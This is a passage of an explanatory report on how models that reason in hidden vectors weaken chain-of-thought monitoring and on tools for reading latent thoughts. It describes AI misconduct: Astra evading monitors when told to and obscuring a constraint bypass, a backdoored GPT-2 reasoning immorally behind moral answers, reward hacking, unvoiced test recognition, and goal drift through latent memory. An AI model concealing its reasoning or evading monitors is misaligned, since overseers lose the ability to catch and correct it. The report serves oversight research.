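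Companies may not wait for such an experiment. Feedback adds about 1% to the cost of writing each token, less than a larger ordinary model would add. A company serving hundreds of millions of users could adopt feedback for the savings alone, even if a model with feedback never reasons better than a larger one that relies on text.

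## What GPT-6 Astra shows about recurrence and monitoring

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly the first frontier model to run layers more than once before producing each token. It is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Researchers disagree about how much repeating layers contributed to the added difficulty, because Astra also improved on Sol in many other ways.

### The report and OpenAI's reply

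On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. That person said the technique improved performance but would lead Astra and models like it to reveal less of their thinking. This wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

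According to Hashim, Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt accepted that the looping seemed limited, so Astra would still depend on written reasoning to some extent. Greenblatt worried most about later models that might reason almost entirely in latent space. Greenblatt had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened.

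Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, first responded with an expletive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wanted to prevent a race to build unmonitorable models, and to reassure readers he said that the computation depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

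This calmed some of the critics. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, had called the report very bad if true, but now said the change was apparently only a minor increase in opaque serial depth. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Several safety experts also told Kahn that they feared the precedent more than the effect on Astra's own reasoning.

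OpenAI's public statements covered only part of the story:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Astra reuses some of its layers | The Information's unnamed source. Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible | OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, in its safety documents |

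Pachocki's number rules out long chains of continuous thoughts between one word and the next. It doesn't establish how much deeper Astra is than Sol, which is the comparison that matters for explaining the decline. If GPT-4 has depth d and the statement also covers Sol, Astra and Sol could be equally deep, or Astra could be up to four times as deep, with Sol at 0.5d and Astra at 2d.

A small increase in depth can also have a large effect. In Merrill and Sabharwal's calculations, a transformer with two and a half times as many layers could track sequences thousands of times as long. Those are theoretical limits for one kind of problem, but they show why doubling a model's depth may more than double what it can work out without writing out its reasoning.

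### What each monitor could see

On the day of The Information's report, OpenAI promised to release Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, according to Gizmodo. Two days later, the company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper calling for developers to report on monitorability.

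OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the measurements, which build on the test suite OpenAI introduced in 2025. In each test, one model, the monitor, reads the record of another model's work and answers a question about it. In some tests, the researchers change the prompt, and the monitor must tell whether the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the model took or predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

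The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = share of true cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared.

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and gave it three different views of the same work:

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
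|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, though the gap narrows in longer chains |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything the model writes | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors limited to actions, so Astra's written reasoning is still valuable evidence, but there is less of it. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitorability to short chains of thought that leave out or weaken what the monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains more often. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol, its reasoning was harder to monitor in almost every test.

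When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three sets of tests but remained in two others. One of these two sets concerned destructive actions. In the other, a patient's opinion in a health query shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning appeared independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues found the same kind of omission in thyroid diagnoses.

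When a coding task was impossible to complete under its rules, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modular design, while Sol more openly described its own as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI notes that Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment, but it does make the text more ambiguous.

Astra's better score for actions doesn't make up for this. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In other tests, the difference came from small samples or from cases where Sol's behaviour confused the monitor. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task required it to write out.

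Lower monitorability also complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, as OpenAI's production monitor does, then

flags = incidents × share of incidents caught.

Suppose both models misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's incidents but only 40% of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. The real drop in detection may be much smaller, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra stays within its authorised limits. But any drop makes a decrease in flags harder to interpret. OpenAI later revised the card, advising readers to consider its alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring.

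### Control over the written chain

A model that can change its chain of thought (CoT) on request might also be able to change it to mislead a monitor, so developers want this ability, called CoT controllability, to be low. Reasoning models had little of it when OpenAI tested them in March 2026, but six months later Astra could often change its reasoning on request.

The test, CoT-Control, pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or to use only lower-case letters. It contains more than 13,000 tasks, and OpenAI reports results for three sets of questions within it. Longer chains are harder to control, so a model that writes less can appear to have more control than it does. OpenAI therefore compared chains of similar length. For those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the results were:

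| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra before release and found a similar difference. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

One of OpenAI's examples suggests that these scores partly reflect whether a question needs written working. Astra was told to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. A model that can recall a fact in one pass can write about something else and still answer correctly. On a problem that needed written working, Astra would have had to choose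 between following the instruction and solving the problem.

Some of the rise in controllability may therefore reflect a rise in no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the question at OpenAI, said the two were strongly correlated across a few generations of models. But Astra also has better control over the reasoning it writes out. In another example, it worked through a physics calculation in alternating capital and lowercase letters, and the written reasoning still contained the calculation.

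AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol. People can generally understand Astra's raw text, but it contains more phrases with no clear meaning than Sol's does. AISI had preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a long task, which would matter for agents that work for hours.

### Half an hour of mathematics without writing

AISI's most striking result concerned mathematics competition problems that the models had to answer without a chain of thought. The measure, a time horizon, rates problems by how long they take people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol's horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9. The increase is

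30.9 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 8.6,

or a little over three doublings in one generation of models.

AISI cautions that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If the test problems, or close variants, appeared in Astra's training data, the model could have recalled some answers instead of working them out. AISI also had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and did not test whether the model evades monitors. It therefore concludes only that Astra has abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

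Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean Astra can silently plan for half an hour. Competition problems are short and self-contained, and people spend much of their time on them doing algebra that a network may do quickly. Planning sabotage involves files, colleagues and unexpected results, and nobody has measured a no-CoT horizon for that kind of planning.

One critic guessed that general progress would have raised the horizon from 3.6 minutes to between five and nine minutes, which would leave a further factor of 3.4 to 6.2 unexplained. The guess is informal, and contamination could account for some or all of the difference, but the size of the jump is the main reason to look for causes beyond ordinary improvement.

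### OpenAI's explanation and its November study

Korbak said in September that OpenAI initially believed the decline came from a jump in general intelligence, not from changes to the architecture or from training that directly rewarded certain kinds of reasoning. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) added in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in words, and that models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.

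Pachocki's other explanation was that it is harder for developers to leave an agent's private reasoning free of training pressure. Agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with instructions to software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

OpenAI's 10 November study separately examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. It found that lower perplexity and "some architectural changes" improved what models can do without a chain of thought.

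This partly revises the September account by treating architecture as relevant, although the study's summary doesn't specify the changes or single out Astra's loops. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI's use of recurrence was too limited to make much difference.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens, and the model gives the correct token at position i a probability pᵢ, then

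log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + … + log p_N) ÷ N.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its base models, which have only been through pretraining, on code that it kept out of their training. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the results as evidence that pretraining is still producing gains. Pachocki released the numbers to promote perplexity as a measure that developers could share, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

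Better prediction can require more computation that the model doesn't write out. Suppose a text contains "17 × 23 = 391" with no working. Unless the model remembers the product, it can predict "391" confidently only by multiplying within a single pass. If training raises the probability of that token from 10% to 80%, the token's loss falls from 2.30 to 0.22. Code and mathematical writing often give a result without the working behind it. A model that learns to predict such results will need to write out less of its own working.

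This relationship seems to hold beyond OpenAI. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the finished model's no-CoT ability. According to *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the analysis included a check on 25 open models. That check estimated perplexity on an AI alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

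Barlark also estimates the no-CoT horizon of OpenAI's internal model at 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes, and forecasts a horizon of an hour during 2027 if the trend continues. AISI's figure of 30.9 minutes for Astra is higher than that central estimate, even though Astra is an older model. The two figures may come from different tests, or contamination may have raised AISI's.

### Loops or general ability

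Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought, since a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. Raschka also found Astra better than its predecessor in practically every category. On ARC-AGI-3, a test based on logic puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%.

The system card is consistent with this argument but can't confirm it. Any model that can do more without writing would likely produce short and empty chains, whether that ability came from loops, extra layers or better pretraining. The evidence on controllability supports Raschka more strongly, because it isn't obvious why running layers twice would enable a model to reason in alternating capitals, and OpenAI's November study linked controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data instead.

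The decline also extends beyond one company's architecture. In its pre-release tests, AISI has been tracking the properties that make frontier models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

But general capability doesn't fully explain Astra's jump in controllability. Controllability rose only slightly in Claude Mythos 5.1 and not at all in Gemini 4 Argon, and it probably would have risen more in both if greater intelligence were enough. The comparison with Claude is imperfect because earlier Claude models already had much higher controllability than OpenAI's, so part of Astra's rise may have been catching up.

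OpenAI's training also seems to have changed. Critics point out that in the company's March research, reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning. Korbak reported that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Several possible reasons have little to do with loops: new training tasks, accidental pressure on the reasoning, and pretraining text that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor chains of thought.

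The best evidence that loops contributed comes from comparing models at the same perplexity. According to Barlark, OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line for perplexity and capability without a chain of thought. When a line is fitted to so few models, an outlier at the end pulls the line towards it, so Astra appeared to be on trend. When draganover refitted the line without Astra, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. Both models could apparently do far more without a chain of thought than their perplexity would predict.

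Giving the gap in standard deviations makes the result sound better understood than it is, because the unit depends on how far the earlier models typically fell from the line. If the fit uses a logarithmic scale and they typically missed by 10%, then 6.6 standard deviations would mean a result about 1.9 times as high as predicted (1.1^6.6 ≈ 1.9). If they missed by 40%, it would mean about 9 times. Contamination could put a model above the line, though it would have to affect both benchmarks. The comparison also can't separate the effect of loops from that of anything else that changed between Sol and Astra.

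Comparing models at equal perplexity may also understate what loops do. Looping can itself improve a model's predictions, and that part of its effect would count as better pretraining. If h is the no-CoT horizon and ℓ the log-perplexity, a simple version of the relationship is

log h = a − b × ℓ + c,

where a and b describe the trend for ordinary models and c is whatever looping adds at the same perplexity. Looping could raise h both through c and by lowering ℓ, but only c would show up as a departure from the trend.

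Researchers could measure the whole effect of the loops by training two models alike, one with loops and one without, and comparing their no-CoT horizons. Comparing versions with and without loops that have equal perplexity would isolate c. OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could run these comparisons at a scale close to Astra's.

draganover argues that architecture can raise no-CoT capability on top of the gains from better prediction. If so, a company that gave up loops would still see its models grow harder to monitor as pretraining improved, and a company that held perplexity constant could still make them harder to monitor by adding loops.

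## Whether latent reasoning can be read by other means

As models write out less of their reasoning, overseers could try to read the vectors instead. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, already do this with ordinary models. Some of their tools check a vector for a single property, and others describe it in words. These tools can recover information that a model never wrote down. But most tests have used models that reason in text, and the tests on continuous thoughts have used small models.

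### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates whether a vector has one particular property, such as whether it comes from a model that is planning to deceive someone. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(property present) = σ(w · z + b).

Here z is the vector, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers find w and b by training on vectors for which they already know the answer. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a probe needs about 4,096 multiplications, compared with billions for a forward pass, so it can check every token or continuous thought with almost no extra computation.

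The main difficulty in training a probe is getting examples with known answers. Someone reading a written chain of thought may notice a kind of misconduct nobody anticipated, but a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. It also learns whatever best separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the property the researchers intended.

### Bad reasoning behind good answers

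*Ulterior Motives* tested probes on a model trained to reason immorally while still giving moral answers. The dataset, MoralChain, consists of 12,000 short social scenarios, with 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Each scenario describes a situation, a person's intention, a social norm, a moral action and an immoral action. GPT-4o wrote two five-step lines of reasoning for each scenario. One considers the norm and ends with the moral action. The other considers deception and harmful options, and may end with either action.

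The model was the small version of GPT-2, trained in stages like Coconut's. Two special tokens in the prompt controlled its behaviour. An arming token made it follow the immoral reasoning but still give the moral answer. Adding a release token made it give the immoral answer, while the release token alone was meant to have no effect.

| Special tokens in the prompt | Share of training examples | Reasoning taught | Moral answers in testing |
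|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | 20% | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | 20% | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | 20% | Immoral | 12.4% |

This design lets researchers identify the bad reasoning without interpreting any vectors. The model counts as armed if adding the release token would make it give an immoral answer.

A separate probe for each of six continuous thoughts learned to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only the release token. These two groups led to different answers, so a probe might have learned only to predict the answer. The probes were then tested on prompts with only the arming token and prompts with neither token, which led to almost the same answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

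| Thought | Accuracy when answers differed | Accuracy when answers were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

Plots of the vectors showed a similar pattern, with armed runs starting near the runs that ended in immoral answers and then moving towards the ordinary runs. *Ulterior Motives* interprets this as planning followed by suppression and recommends that monitors focus on early thoughts.

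A simpler possible explanation is that the probes detected traces of the arming token instead of immoral reasoning, since in both comparisons only one group of prompts contained it. Such traces could also fade from one thought to the next. The release token offered a way to check this, because on its own it left the model's reasoning moral. If a probe could tell prompts with only the release token from prompts with neither token, then a token can leave detectable traces without changing the reasoning. *Ulterior Motives* does not report that comparison.

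Even 89.4% accuracy would be too low for routine monitoring. If one run in 1,000 were armed and the probe were equally accurate on armed and unarmed runs, it would raise about 118 false alarms for every armed run it caught. With a stricter threshold, the probe would raise fewer false alarms but miss more armed runs.

Planted behaviour is also easier to find than misalignment that develops during training. A special token turns on the bad reasoning, so researchers can produce thousands of labelled examples and compare them with identical prompts without the token. A model that gradually learned to mislead its developers would have no such switch, and its aims might affect only a few decisions. *Ulterior Motives* also notes that a larger model might spread the relevant information more widely across its vectors, and that social scenarios may differ from long agent tasks.

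Work on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, comes closer to natural misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time. Researchers can often collect labelled examples of cheating by checking whether an agent really completed its task, but it is much harder to label a plan that a model has not yet acted on.

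### Can a readable thought be trusted?

Probes can find information in a vector even if the model doesn't use that information. Two 2026 studies looked for meaning in continuous thoughts and then changed the thoughts to see what happened. They reached quite different conclusions.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, compared continuous thoughts with the vectors that a model produces when it writes out each step. A linear formula could convert one into the other fairly well. When the researchers passed thoughts through the model's output layer, the most likely token was correct 38% of the time. They then changed the thoughts in several ways. The last column below converts the paper's average changes in log-probability into multiples.

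| Change to the thoughts | Answers that changed | Target answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% | × 0.86 |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% | × 0.89 |
| Turn an early thought towards the answer | 21.5% | × 2.3 |
| Adjust an early thought to make the correct answer likelier | 24.1% | × 2.8 |
| Substitute thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | × 0.95 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are compressed but faithful records of reasoning steps and that people can steer them. They also used related edits to improve accuracy without retraining the model.

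The evidence that editing continuous thoughts can steer a model's answers is stronger than the evidence that those thoughts faithfully record its reasoning. Removing every thought left almost nine answers in ten unchanged, so the model seldom depended on them. Substituting written reasoning from another problem changed 95.0% of answers, compared with 2.5% when continuous thoughts were substituted. In the successful edits, the researchers aimed for an answer they already knew. These edits show that an early thought can influence the answer, but an overseer who doesn't know the answer would still have to work out what the thought means.

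Aswal and colleagues tested whether readable thoughts are evidence of latent reasoning. Earlier researchers had passed CODI's thoughts through the output layer and found intermediate results from the written solution, such as 12 in a problem that requires 3 × 4. Aswal and colleagues found the same, but they found more matches overall in a model that used filler tokens in place of fed-back vectors. In every model they tested, the thoughts followed the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps. A readable number in a thought therefore doesn't show that the model calculated it by feeding vectors back.

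They also looked for the directions in each thought to which the model's errors were most sensitive. Removing those directions lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Researchers could focus their monitoring on these directions, although the method doesn't reveal what the directions mean. Aswal and colleagues warn of "false interpretability", in which a monitor follows a pattern that makes sense to people while the computation behind the answer happens elsewhere.

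These results don't rule out what Chang and colleagues found, since a vector can be steerable and contain readable information even if the model rarely needs it. But they compared their readings with unconverted vectors and random guessing, not with a model that lacked continuous thoughts, so the claim that the thoughts are faithful records is premature.

The same caution applies to newer tools for reading vectors. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a vector would affect later computation and uses this to list the concepts the vector represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar vectors and largely discards groups that give poor readings. This version finds intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary. Aswal and colleagues cite an experiment in which readings from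 the original lens suggested a strategy, but the results of changing the corresponding directions did not support it.

### Turning a vector into sentences

A probe tests a model's activations, the vectors inside it, for one property, and a lens turns them into a list of words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that earlier tools taught the company a great deal about activations, but their outputs were still complex. A natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs that anyone can read.

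Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Calling the rebuilt version ĥ, training minimises

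‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two. Nobody has to supply a correct description of h.

The copies can't do this at first, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text, emphasising what a model would use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

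Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser tries out descriptions and earns more reward when the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The researchers score the result as

variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average error when always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

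### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had decided the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

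In another test, the researchers rigged a software tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing computation showed the same. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

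In the audit, the researchers also looked for cases where Claude recognised a test without writing that it had. For each transcript, they read descriptions from 50 random points in Claude's responses and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those 10 sets Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged only two of 50 transcripts from real internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never increased the share flagged, and often lowered it.

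Vector readings may work better alongside text than in place of it. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, its written reasoning revealed suspicion more often than descriptions of its vectors did. The 50 points where the vectors were read usually fell outside the short passage where Claude expressed suspicion, and even descriptions from neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Agents with the tool could identify the cause of its behavior without seeing the training data. But the result depended on which layer the tool read. The descriptions mentioned the reward system at a layer just before the middle of the network, but only some of the resulting habits at a later layer.

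### Why a good reconstruction can mislead

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, even if they are false or make no sense to people. In principle, the two could develop a code that people can't read. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The finished tools showed little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think a code would probably emerge if they trained the tools hard enough.

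Descriptions in plain language can be false too. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text didn't mention. Such a claim can still help the reconstructor, because it points to the right subject. Removing true claims generally harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a single claim was true. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

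A description can also score highly and still omit the most important fact. Suppose 2% of the variation in a model's activations reflects whether it intends to carry out a request or sabotage it. A description that captured everything except this intention would score 0.98. The actual scores of 0.6 to 0.8 leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. The verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words.

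Editing a description gives better evidence, because it tests whether the description matches something the model uses. In one experiment, Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the description captured some of the plan, but probably not all of it.

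A model that reasons in vectors would pose further problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can compare a description with the text the model has just read or written, but after a thousand continuous thoughts, the only text available might be the original question. The training on summaries would have the same weakness, since a summary of the question wouldn't cover the thoughts that followed it.

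The computation required would also be a problem. The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes and writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Each token and each continuous thought takes one forward pass, so describing a thought would take about 500 times as much computation as producing it. An overseer could read a small sample of the thoughts, but might miss a crucial step, as happened in the blackmail test.

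### DiffusionGemma's readable drafts

DiffusionGemma, an open text diffusion model from Google (2026), starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together for up to 48 rounds, instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines what passes from one round to the next. Along with the draft text, each position carries a soft token, which blends the vectors for the likely words.

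If people can't read these drafts and vectors, the model can do a great deal of hidden reasoning before the final text appears:

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary version | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the drafts are unreadable | 608,016 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the drafts are readable | 23,571 |

The middle figure is 28.6 times the ordinary model's depth, and the last is only 1.1 times. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would make the middle figure about a third as large. These figures use Google DeepMind's counting method, so they aren't comparable with Redwood Research's.

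To find out which case applies, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the carried vectors, keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spreading the remaining probability evenly. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The researchers then examined the tokens remaining as the model answered 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% matched or closely resembled a word at the same position or nearby in the final text. The vectors therefore consisted mostly of guesses at the final answer.

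Some reasoning still appeared only in the drafts. In one task, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it, so the digit never appeared in the final text. In another task, it had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining its answer. It first wrote 9, then worked through the explanation and changed the answer to 8. Someone reading only the final text would think the answer came first.

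DiffusionGemma did about as well as the ordinary Gemma model on OpenAI's monitorability tests, even though it wrote less reasoning. But its responses filled many blocks of 256 tokens, and the model finishes each block before starting the next, so its longer reasoning still passed through ordinary text. Engels and colleagues did not test whether reasoning within a single block is equally easy to monitor.

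This is the most encouraging result for a model that carries vectors between steps, but it depends on the model's design. DiffusionGemma builds each carried vector from the vectors for words, so a list of likely tokens captures most of its content. Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer feed back the top-layer vector without reducing it to token probabilities. Engels and colleagues also warn that different training, such as a large amount of reinforcement learning, could make even a model like DiffusionGemma harder to read.

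### What a frontier model would have to show

Anthropic is putting more effort into monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because its models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning. It argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

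Claude models still write out much of their reasoning, however. A stronger test of these tools would use a frontier-scale model that had learned long latent reasoning through reinforcement learning, rather than by compressing written solutions. One team could give several copies of the model different hidden aims, some planted directly and others produced by flawed rewards. A second team, which didn't know the aims, would try to find them from the vectors. Comparing the second team's success with that of a text monitor on a similar model that reasons in words would show how much oversight was lost in the switch to vectors.

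The second team would also need to show that its readings matched what the model was doing. If a reading at the thousandth thought suggested that the model planned to hide a file, changing the part of the vector behind that reading should change the plan, while a random change of the same size should not. The team would also need to test honest copies of the model to measure false alarms, because a company running millions of tasks a day couldn't investigate even 1% of them by hand.

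The readings would also have to stay accurate as training continued. A probe's weights are fixed, so it can fail if the model starts to represent the same intention in a different direction. If developers kept changing the model until the probe stopped raising alarms, they could select for intentions that the probe can't detect, as they could with a monitor that reads text. Retraining the probe would require new examples of the misconduct, which would be harder to find without written reasoning.

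## How lasting latent memory could change a model's goals

A model with a lasting latent memory would keep changing after its release, even if nobody trained it again. Conclusions it reached in vectors during one task could affect its behavior weeks later. The memory that helps an agent learn its job might therefore also change the agent's goals, and that change would be harder to notice in vectors than in text.

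### Hidden reasoning across short sessions

A lasting memory of vectors removes the limit on opaque serial depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, because each stored vector can build on earlier ones. If one pass through a model has depth d, and the model reads, processes and rewrites its memory n times, the hidden chain of computation behind a stored vector can be as long as

n × d.

For the 60-layer model in the earlier example, d is 5,160. An agent that read and rewrote its memory 20 times a day would complete 1,000 rounds in 50 working days. The chain could then be 5,160,000 steps long, as long as with 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row, although no single session would look deep. The model's size and the length of its text determine d but do not limit n. An operator could limit the number of writes, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect any such limit to be too high to offer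 much assurance.

A memory design adds depth when it returns results from late layers to early ones. In the extreme case that Sheffield and colleagues describe, a model records its top-layer vector after each token, and the bottom layer can read it at the next token, which would make the memory a form of latent reasoning. Text notes don't add depth, and a plain saved key-value cache doesn't have to either. If the software loads the cached vectors back into the layers that produced them, the model in effect continues one long conversation.

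But a latent reasoner might produce 1,000 continuous thoughts in minutes, while the agent above needs ten weeks, during which people can watch what it does. Sheffield and colleagues suggest an alternative definition for anyone concerned only with fast loops, which excludes loops that repeat daily or weekly.

Some people argue that stored knowledge is much less dangerous than hidden reasoning. If a model can't work out how to evade its monitors in one pass, it has to write that reasoning down, whether it learned the relevant facts before or after release. The exception would be a memory that already contained a complete strategy. This argument is persuasive for a memory that stores documents and facts, but weaker for one that stores the model's own conclusions, because an agent could build up a strategy over many sessions, one small step at a time. Changed goals also don't need long reasoning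 to take effect. For example, an agent that has come to value closing tickets over producing working software can act on that preference in a single pass.

### Learning from the wrong incentives

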